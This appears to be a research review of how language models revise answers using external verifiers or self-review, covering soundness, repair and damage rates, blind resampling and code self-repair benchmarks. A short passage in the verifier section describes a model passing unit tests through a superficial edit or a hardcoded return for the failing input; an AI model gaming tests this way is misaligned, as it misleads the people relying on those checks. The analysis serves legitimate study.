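# How language models use feedback from external verifiers, and how they reason without tests

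## Verifiers, feedback loops and how improvement is measured

People use language models to write code, solve mathematical problems and draw up plans, but the first answer may be wrong, so many systems have the model try again. Sometimes a verifier, which is anything outside the model that judges an answer, checks the first attempt. It might be a test that runs the code, a proof checker that goes through an argument line by line, or a grader that compares the answer with an answer key. At other times the model reviews its answer without any outside information about whether it was right, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction.

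Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much either kind of second try achieves. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the early work and found that revision helped where reliable outside feedback existed. Except on a few unusually well-suited tasks, nobody had shown convincingly that a model could improve its answers through prompting alone. The survey also found that researchers often failed to compare revision with strong alternatives, which matters because the same experiment can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison.

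### One function and one failing test

Suppose someone asks a model for a function called `median` that returns the middle value of a list of numbers or, when the list has an even length, the average of the two middle values. The model writes a function that sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. The task comes with two unit tests, each of which calls the function on one input and compares the result with the expected value. The function passes one test by returning 2 for [3, 1, 2], but fails the other because it returns 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2], where the correct value is 2.5.

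When the code fails its tests, a controlling program sends the model a new prompt, which may include the failed code and the test output, to get a corrected version. The program then reruns the tests, and repeats the process until every test passes or it reaches the limit on attempts. Kamoi and colleagues divide this process into an initial response, feedback and refinement. It is usually called self-repair when the answer being revised is a program. The process changes the text of the prompt but not the model itself.

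The feedback can carry very different amounts of information. For `median`, the options run roughly as follows:

- Nothing. The model gets the original prompt again, without the failed code. This is blind resampling.
- A verdict: "The function is incorrect."
- The facts of the failure: "median([4, 1, 3, 2]) returned 3; expected 2.5."
- An explanation: "For lists of even length the function returns the upper middle value instead of averaging the two."

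Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small code models on nearly this ladder, except that the top rung asked the model to make its own diagnosis of the failure before rewriting. Verma treats the bare verdict as a placebo, a message that looks like feedback but carries no diagnostic information. That is reasonable, since in a loop that runs only after failures, a second request already implies that the first answer was wrong. However, the verdict came with the failed program attached. Real feedback messages also usually combine the old code, the facts of the failure and an instruction to try again. A gain could come from any of these, so İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated them.

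A verifier can end the loop when a program passes the tests, and it can give the model feedback for its next try. Blind resampling uses only the first role. The verifier tests each new program until one passes, without returning the results to the model.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one. For verifiers that make random checks, both properties are matters of degree. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines soundness error as accepting a false claim, even when whoever supplies the proof is trying to cheat, and completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true claim.

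Some problems have sound verifiers that take minutes to write. One is graph colouring, which Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring can be hard, but their verifier checks one with a single loop over the links, comparing the colours at the two ends of each.

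Unit tests are usually unsound because they check only a few inputs, while the specification covers all of them. Suppose the model repairs `median` by returning the average of the whole list whenever the length is even. For [4, 1, 3, 2] that average is 2.5, which is also the median, so both tests pass. But for [1, 2, 3, 100] the function returns 26.5 instead of 2.5. This is a false pass, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The model has made a superficial edit, which changes the text but leaves the fault in place. A genuine correction would make the function meet the full specification. A model could also pass the tests more crudely, by adding a line that returns 2.5 only for the exact list in the failing test.

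Researchers partly guard against false passes by splitting the tests. The model gets results from the visible tests while it works, and hidden tests score the final answer. İşcan, for example, counts a problem as solved only if the same program passes both sets. Hidden tests make false passes rarer but don't rule them out, because they are also finite in number.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a formal verification tool that checks Rust programs against a mathematical specification. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification for every permitted input, but Verus also rejects some correct programs. Accurate unit tests, by contrast, pass every correct program but also some incorrect ones. Verus's guarantee is only as good as the specification. If a specification for sorting required only that the output be in order, a program that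 always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

### Counting success

The commonest score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single answer. Its relative pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model produces n answers to a problem and c of them pass, Wilf and colleagues estimate it in the standard way:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers fail. If three of ten answers pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is about 53%. Verma instead uses pass@1 to mean the share of tasks on which at least one of the first k attempts passes. That share cannot fall as k grows, whatever the prompts contain.

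Improvement over several rounds also has two common measures. Raw gain is the rise in accuracy in percentage points, and normalised gain is that rise as a share of the problems first left unsolved. The two can rank models in opposite orders. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two OpenAI models revise their answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and used the answer key to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 went from 75.9% to 84.3% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 97.5%. GPT-3.5 had the larger raw gain, 8.4 points against 2.0, but GPT-4 could gain at most 4.5 points, so its normalised gain was larger, 44% against 35%. However, GPT-4's normalised gain is based on very few problems, since it was tested on 200, missed nine at first and corrected four of those through revision.

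### Repair and damage

Accuracy before and after a revision conceals two opposite movements. Let a be the share of problems that the model first gets right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Of the a that began right, a(1 − d) survive. Of the 1 − a that began wrong, the revision rescues (1 − a)r. Accuracy after one revision is therefore

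a' = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a from both sides leaves a change of (1 − a)r − ad. This is positive only when (1 − a)r is larger than ad, which, for any damage rate above zero, means

r/d > a/(1 − a)

In April 2026, Liu and Meng proposed this inequality in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* as the rule for when a model should keep revising. Reitich (2026) uses the same equation in *Correction and Corruption* and stresses that it is an accounting identity. It holds exactly for any set of problems on which someone has counted the repairs and the damage, but the rates may differ on another set.

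The threshold rises steeply with starting accuracy. Reitich calculates that, for revision to improve accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate when a model starts at 75%, and more than 19 times when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a revision that damages more than one in nineteen right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

Whether a model gains from revising its answers depends partly on how many it got right at first. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models that revised their answers with no outside information. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose 25.5 points, because it started at 17% and had few right answers to lose. On yes-or-no reading questions, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made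 only 5% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy fell 1.1 points because it started at 89%, with few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose.

For strong models, the damage rate usually matters most. Liu and Meng tried to lower it directly by prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first. The damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain.

With a = 0.8, r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the model gets 80 out of 100 problems right. If it revises every answer, it spoils 8 right ones and repairs 4 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.76. A perfect verifier, both sound and complete, would stop the loop on the 80 right answers. The model would then revise only the 20 wrong ones, repair 4, and finish at 0.84. The repair rate is the same in both cases, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from leaving right answers alone.

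More rounds widen the gap. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyses the case where each round uses only the previous answer, so the two rates for a given question stay fixed. Accuracy then moves towards r/(r + d), which is two thirds in the example, and the unverified loop falls from 0.8 to 0.76 and then 0.73 in the first two rounds. With a perfect verifier, d is zero and the limit is 1. Real loops level off well below 1, presumably because the easy repairs come first and the repair rate falls as the remaining problems get harder.

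Most verifiers are imperfect, and the equation stretches to fit them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a version for errors; rewritten for accuracy, with s as the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags and f as the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, it reads

a' = a(1 − fd) + (1 − a)sr

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the model in the example ends with an accuracy of about 0.83, nearly as good as with a perfect verifier. An incomplete verifier raises f, and each false alarm may lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. An unsound verifier lowers s because it accepts some wrong answers, which then go uncorrected.

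### What a rise in accuracy can show

A loop that revises only answers already known to be wrong cannot lower accuracy. It raises accuracy by (1 − a)r, where a is the initial accuracy and r is the fraction of wrong answers that revision corrects. A rise alone is therefore not evidence that the model understood its feedback, because any process that produces new answers will also raise accuracy if some of them are correct.

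Huang and colleagues made the point with random guessing. On CommonSenseQA, a set of questions with five options each, they replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried, stopping once the answer matched the key. On average, guessing corrects a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second. Starting from GPT-3.5's answers, two rounds of guessing raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with 89.7% when the model revised its own answers. Starting from GPT-4's answers, guessing reached 91.0% and the model's revisions reached 85.5%. After four rounds, guessing reaches 100% because every option has been tried.

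Huang and colleagues concluded that such gains mean little in mathematics, where anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. Kamoi and colleagues also class answer-key feedback as unrealistic. The objection is much weaker for code, because people often have tests before they have a program that passes them. A loop that stops when the tests pass is then useful in practice, though it remains doubtful whether the content of the feedback contributed anything.

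To measure whether feedback helps, one has to compare it with retrying without feedback, using the same verifier and the same number of tries. Even without feedback, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it 76% of the time in four independent attempts with a sound verifier (1 − 0.7⁴). Verma credits a loop that uses k extra samples only with what it achieves beyond k samples drawn without feedback. In one of Verma's results, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 56.6% of a set of short Python tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight rounds of test feedback, a gain of 12.2 points. Blind resampling with the same allowance reached 74.9%, which is 6.1 points higher than the feedback loop.

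The pattern also appears beyond small code models. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025), four rounds of error correction roughly doubled the success rate of OpenAI's o1-mini on planning tasks, but repeating the original prompt worked about as well as giving detailed error messages.

A fair comparison with blind resampling needs randomness in the retries, because a model that always picks its most likely next piece of text will return the same program every time, and resampling will show no benefit. Methods given the same number of tries may also use different amounts of computation. With Verma's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the feedback loop produced about twice as much text as blind resampling, but with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters it produced only about a tenth more. İşcan kept the output limit equal but not the length of the prompts, which grow when they include old code and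 test results.

Blind resampling can also only find answers that the model sometimes produces without feedback. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* covers obscure chemical identities that a model never learned and has almost no chance of getting right on a retry. A verifier that only flags these errors adds almost nothing to accuracy, however many it catches. The answers improve only when the feedback supplies the missing value.

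## Self-review and correct checkers on reasoning and planning problems

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models reason better after reviewing their own answers. Huang and colleagues reran some of the methods on datasets where the reported gains were large and found that the gains depended on the answer key.

The experiments used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. After its first answer, the model was prompted to look for problems in it, then prompted again to write a new answer based on what it had found. Each model went through these two steps at most twice. In one version the answer key determined when to stop, and in the other the model decided for itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

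| Model and dataset | First answer | With the answer key | Alone, one round | Alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

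Without the answer key, no model finished above its starting score on any dataset. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, which were tested only without the key, also lost accuracy.

The small losses are weak evidence of harm because each model except GPT-3.5 answered at most 200 questions per dataset. GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K, for example, amounts to three questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance, but the review prompt may be partly responsible. The wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a prompt to reconsider biases the model towards one of them. The prompt's wording also affected Llama-2, which lost 18.5 points on GSM8K in the first round when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, and 4 points when the prompt asked for a check and an explanation. No wording produced a gain, however, so the evidence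 that review failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Some of the earlier gains had other causes. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate a question. With three copies and nine responses in total, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Another gain came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task that required the model to use 20 to 30 given words, the first prompt never clearly told it to use all of them, and the feedback prompt then pointed out the missing ones. Revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

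### Sound verifiers on puzzles and plans

Stechly and colleagues studied the same question using problems that a short program can check. In Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. It also had to colour graphs and solve Blocksworld problems, which involve finding a sequence of legal moves that rearranges blocks into a target pattern. Mystery Blocksworld has the same underlying problems but disguises the names of the actions and properties. One move, for instance, is called "succumb". There were 100 problems of each kind.

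In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with a prompt containing every earlier attempt and criticism, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the GPT-4 judge with a sound verifier that reported only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error, depending on the condition. Finally, they tried blind resampling, which removed the feedback and the history. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

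| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Blind resampling, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Blind resampling, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
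| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique failed on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring it checked. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing edges that were not in the graph. The self-critique loop therefore discarded correct answers and ended on later, worse ones.

GPT-4 was a better judge on Game of 24, where it rejected 21% of right answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones, but it solved so few puzzles that its judgments still didn't help. In the main test, 5% of its first answers were right. If the same error rates held there, GPT-4 would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 puzzles.

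The last row of the table helps explain the gain. Taking the most common of 15 answers was hardly better than taking one. When a sound verifier chose among 15 answers instead, the score on graph colouring rose from 14% to 40%. GPT-4 could already produce many of the right answers but could not identify them.

With 15 tries, blind resampling, which gives the model no feedback on its failed answers, achieved about 60% of the best gain seen with feedback on Blocksworld, 70% on Game of 24 and all of it on graph colouring. It also used far fewer tokens, since its prompts did not grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

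I would not extend that conclusion to ordinary Blocksworld, though.

 

On Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 87% when told the first error in its plan, 68% when blindly resampled over the same number of tries, and 60% when told only whether the plan was correct, so the content of the feedback clearly helped. On Mystery Blocksworld, which differs only in its names, reporting the first error did not help, and GPT-4 scored 8%, compared with 9% for resampling. GPT-4 could apparently use an exact error message only when it already knew the terms used in the problem.

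Stechly and colleagues propose pairing models with sound verifiers wherever possible, a design known as LLM-Modulo. The model supplies guesses, and an external program accepts or rejects them. For real tasks that lack a single sound verifier, they envision using several partial critics and counting an answer as verified when all accept it. This is weaker, because an answer can satisfy every critic and still be wrong in a way that none of them checks.

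### Self-critique that follows a checking procedure

Later work on the same planning problems got much better results from self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had the model check plans in essentially the same way as a plan-checking program. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, check that they held and write down the resulting state.

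Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5% over up to ten rounds of self-critique. When the model judged each plan five times and went with the majority verdict, accuracy reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it achieved with a real validator. On Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy was 37.8% with self-critique and voting and 37.3% with the validator, so the remaining failures came from the plans Gemini proposed, and better checking could hardly have helped.

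The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because Gemini was a different model from GPT-4 and saw 16 worked examples before planning. But Bohnet and colleagues also compared critique prompts on the same model, using Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks. The model's first plans were right about 56% of the time, and the full procedure raised this to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% when the prompt left out the rules of the domain, and 64.0% when it also left out the numbered steps. When the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning about the plan, accuracy was 57.5%, barely higher than for the first plans.

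The procedure needs a capable enough model. GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. As a judge, Gemini most often erred by accepting wrong plans and rarely rejected right ones, the reverse of GPT-4's behaviour on graph colouring.

### Deciding when to accept a revision

Most questions don't come with rules that a model can check one by one. In September 2026, Zhang asked whether a system could instead predict which answers were worth revising. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model had results on every dataset, so there were 82 combinations of model and dataset.

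Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 cases. The losses were concentrated on BoolQ, where 20 of 28 models did worse. Zhang also tested five revision prompts on 11 models, using the same first answers to BoolQ questions. All five prompts lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change led models to correct more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they made wrong grew faster.

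Some of the gains should be given less weight. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on GSM8K started from 17%, whereas the older Llama-2 started at 62% in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The low starting score probably reflects the test conditions as well as the model. At least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs allowed only 256 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so a second pass may have added working that didn't fit in the first, much as the feedback prompt in the writing task supplied a missing instruction.

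Zhang compared three policies: keep every first answer, accept every revision, or use a gate. The gate is a small classifier that decides whether to ask for a revision based on features of the first response, including the model's confidence and whether the answer is in the expected format. It beats keeping every first answer if the revisions it requests fix more answers than they break. It beats accepting every revision if the revisions it prevents would have broken more answers than they fixed. On Corr2Cause, the gate met only the first condition for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It raised the model's score from 66.6% to 71.3%, but accepting every revision raised it to 77.8%.

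The gate's best result was on BoolQ, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when it revised every answer, and rose to 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, the gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, while accepting every revision would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang's system also chose one of the three policies for each of the 82 combinations, and in 10 of them its choice did worse than keeping the first answers.

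Zhang acknowledges that these results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't show for every gate that the training and test questions were separate. The gate also has to be trained on questions with known answers, although it doesn't need an answer key when it runs.

### Checks by related and unrelated models

Another option is to have a different model do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that judged their own answers, those of relatives in the same family and those of unrelated models. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual recall. Their measure concerns choosing among fresh answers, so the checker never rewrites anything:

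verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the checker accepted 60% of the wrong answers, the gain would shrink to 9 points. A sound verifier has a precision of 100%, so its gain equals the solver's error rate. These gains are limits for unlimited retries, and they assume that the solver has some chance of getting each problem right. In trials with up to ten attempts, Lu and colleagues found that the gain calculated this way predicted the actual improvement well.

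Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated models. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Similarity seems to be part of the reason, since checkers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

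Training for reasoning made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking unrelated models' answers, but reduced what they gained from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suspect that such models have already checked their work by the time they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

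However, phrases that suggest checking are weak evidence that a model is actually checking its work. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined Qwen2.5 and Llama models during reinforcement learning and found a real change of approach in only about 6% of their written reasoning. Accuracy was usually lower when the models changed approach.

### Reasoning models that review themselves

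Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, no longer show the steep losses of 2023 when they review their own answers. Their accuracy mostly stays about the same. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields and up to five turns to improve each answer. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. With no feedback, GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%, o1 from 18.5% to 18.3% and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%.

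The starting scores left plenty of room for improvement, so they cannot explain these results. When the prompt named the checklist items that an answer had failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%. This feedback comes from an answer key and may give away part of the solution, but the result shows that the model could revise an answer when told what was missing.

Strong models have little left to gain on easier problems. GPT-4 solved 5% of Stechly and colleagues' Game of 24 puzzles at the first attempt, but DeepSeek-R1 reached about 87% on the game in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), and the second round of self-correction contributed only one point of that. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found only marginal gains from adding self-correction methods to models that already check their work. The errors that remain may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026),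 the most accurate of three models was a DeepSeek model that got 94% right. It corrected 17% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 27%.

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested research judgement in the newest models in this literature: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models chose between an AI agent's research plan and a version based on a senior researcher's correction. The researcher's version counted as right. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after one review, then fell to 42.3% after a second. The first review changed 422 choices from wrong to right and 302 from right to wrong. The second changed 264 from wrong to right and 305 from right to wrong.

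With two options and a score below 50%, switching choices at random raises accuracy, so the first rise is not enough to show progress. The models changed 29% of their choices in the first review. Changing the same number at random would have brought accuracy to about 45.5%, slightly higher than the models achieved. The test is unusually hard, since Sun and colleagues selected cases on which model responses disagreed, and a researcher's judgement is not a sound verifier. Still, on these cases there was no sign that the models selected which choices to change any better than chance.

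### Whether the 2023 conclusion still holds

The conclusion that models cannot correct their own reasoning is out of date as a general claim. Bohnet and colleagues' planning results contradict it, and so does *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026), a broader study that tested five models on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning questions and word games. Self-review improved the models' pooled score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, in which a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. On these problems, Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

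Huang and colleagues' point that methods should be compared at equal compute still applies. A review takes one or two extra calls to the model, and Stav and colleagues did not test a majority vote with the same number of calls. The objection is fairly weak for satisfiability problems, where Mistral corrected half of its wrong answers and spoiled only 6% of its right ones. A model that was just trying again would have spoiled far more of its right answers.

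On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. According to the transition counts, it changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy rose only because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

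## Repairing short programs from unit-test output

Unit tests for short programs run in seconds, so a model can get outside feedback quickly. Whether self-repair appears to help depends largely on the baseline researchers choose, which may be a single attempt or several fresh ones.

### Gains over a single attempt

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each of 164 problems from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. After each failure, the model received the problem, its previous program and the error message, and wrote a new version. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

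| Model | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, up to five | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 92.2 |

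Every model improved by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two repair rounds produced at least three quarters of each gain. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually repaired 73% of the problems it initially failed, while Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30%.

Some errors were much easier to repair than others. On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of name errors, where the program refers to something that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They fixed only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but returns a wrong value. The message for a name error contains the undefined name, which often makes the fix obvious. After an assertion error, the model has to work out which part of its logic was wrong. Assertion errors were the most common kind for all seven models.

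On MBPP the repair rate for assertion errors was higher, about 63%. Arimbur suggests that faults are easier to find in MBPP's shorter problems. Some of the gain may also have come from learning what the task required, because the models at first saw only a function signature and a description, and a failing test can clarify a detail that the description left open.

Part of the gain also came from formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro started low on HumanEval partly because its reasoning sometimes interfered with the script that extracted its code. Qwen3 had the same problem when Arimbur turned on its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, Qwen3 gained 14.0 points from repair instead of 4.9, but it started at only 75.0% and so finished at 89.0%, below the 92.7% it reached with reasoning off.

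*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports similar gains for OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and smaller ones for two other models. It used 32 problems chosen because models often failed them. Some improvement on these problems is likely regardless of the feedback, since a few of the original failures will have been bad luck.

Arimbur's main experiment also has no control for this, because the models ran without randomness and resampling with the same prompt would have produced the same program. The results therefore show that repair beats stopping after one attempt, but any change to the prompt might have produced some of the gain.

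### The same budget spent on fresh programs

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with blind resampling for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tests used HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a harder set that includes competition questions. For self-repair, the model wrote several initial programs, then one or more repairs of each program that failed. Both methods produced the same total number of programs.

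Whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote 10 initial programs for each APPS problem and repaired each one once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 independent programs. When it wrote two initial programs and repaired each one 10 times, it solved only 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs. Writing more initial programs makes it more likely that at least one is nearly right, whereas repairing a program repeatedly may achieve little if its basic approach is wrong.

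Even with the best division of the budget, repair improved GPT-4's results on APPS by only about 8% over independent sampling. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs, although its relative gains on the competition problems reached 34%. Olausson and colleagues found that models are more likely both to repair a program and to write a correct one from scratch when the problem is easier, which makes it hard to predict which method will do better.

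In this version of the loop, the model explained each failure before trying to correct it, and poor explanations were one obstacle to repair. When programmers wrote the explanations instead for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. GPT-4 had the error message in every case but often could not work out the cause from it.

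Arimbur repeated the comparison between repair and blind resampling with four newer models, giving each method five attempts per HumanEval problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.9% with resampling and 76.8% with repair, while Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both. Repair scored higher than resampling for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more worthwhile as models improve.

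The evidence that repair works better than resampling is thin. Repair beat resampling twice, by about four and six problems, and the conditions differed in more than the feedback. Resampling used random variation in the model's output, while repair always used the most likely output, so the two methods started from different first programs. Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but the repair loop stopped at the first passing program, whereas the resampling totals appear to include all five programs for every problem. Resampling would have used far fewer tokens if it had also stopped at the first success.

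### Small models anchored to their failed programs

Verma avoided these problems by using the same random variation for every kind of retry and stopping each loop at the first success. The experiment tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions, which were blind resampling, the placebo, test feedback and reflection. In the reflection condition, the prompt included the test feedback and a request to diagnose the failure. The model saw its failed program in every condition except blind resampling. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

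| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The placebo column shows that the smallest model did worse than blind resampling because its prompt included the failed program and the notice. Adding only these two lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion, both too much to attribute to chance. Adding the facts of the failure then recovered nothing at 1.5 billion and 2.6 points at 3 billion, though the 2.6-point gain could be chance.

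At 7 billion parameters, the conditions were statistically tied. Reflection scored 0.8 points higher than blind resampling, a difference of three tasks, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Verma attributes the losses to anchoring, the tendency of a model to stay close to a program it has just seen. When models were shown the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under blind resampling. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying by about a third. This may be why reflection did best of the three conditions that showed the failed program, except at 1.5 billion parameters, where all three tied.

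Larger models may benefit more from diagnosing their errors. In Arimbur's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning about the error increased Llama 3.3 70B's gain over two repair rounds from 6.7 to 12.2 points, but increased Llama 3.1 8B's gain only from 9.8 to 11.6. Some of the 70B model's improvement may be noise, since its first-attempt score varied by three points between runs that used the same initial prompt.

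Verma also tested other explanations for the penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost the same amount at full precision, so compressing the model to save memory was not the cause. The penalty also appeared with DeepSeek-Coder, so it was not specific to Qwen. Test feedback scored 11.4 points lower than blind resampling at 1.3 billion parameters and 2.9 points lower at 6.7 billion, although the second gap could be due to chance.

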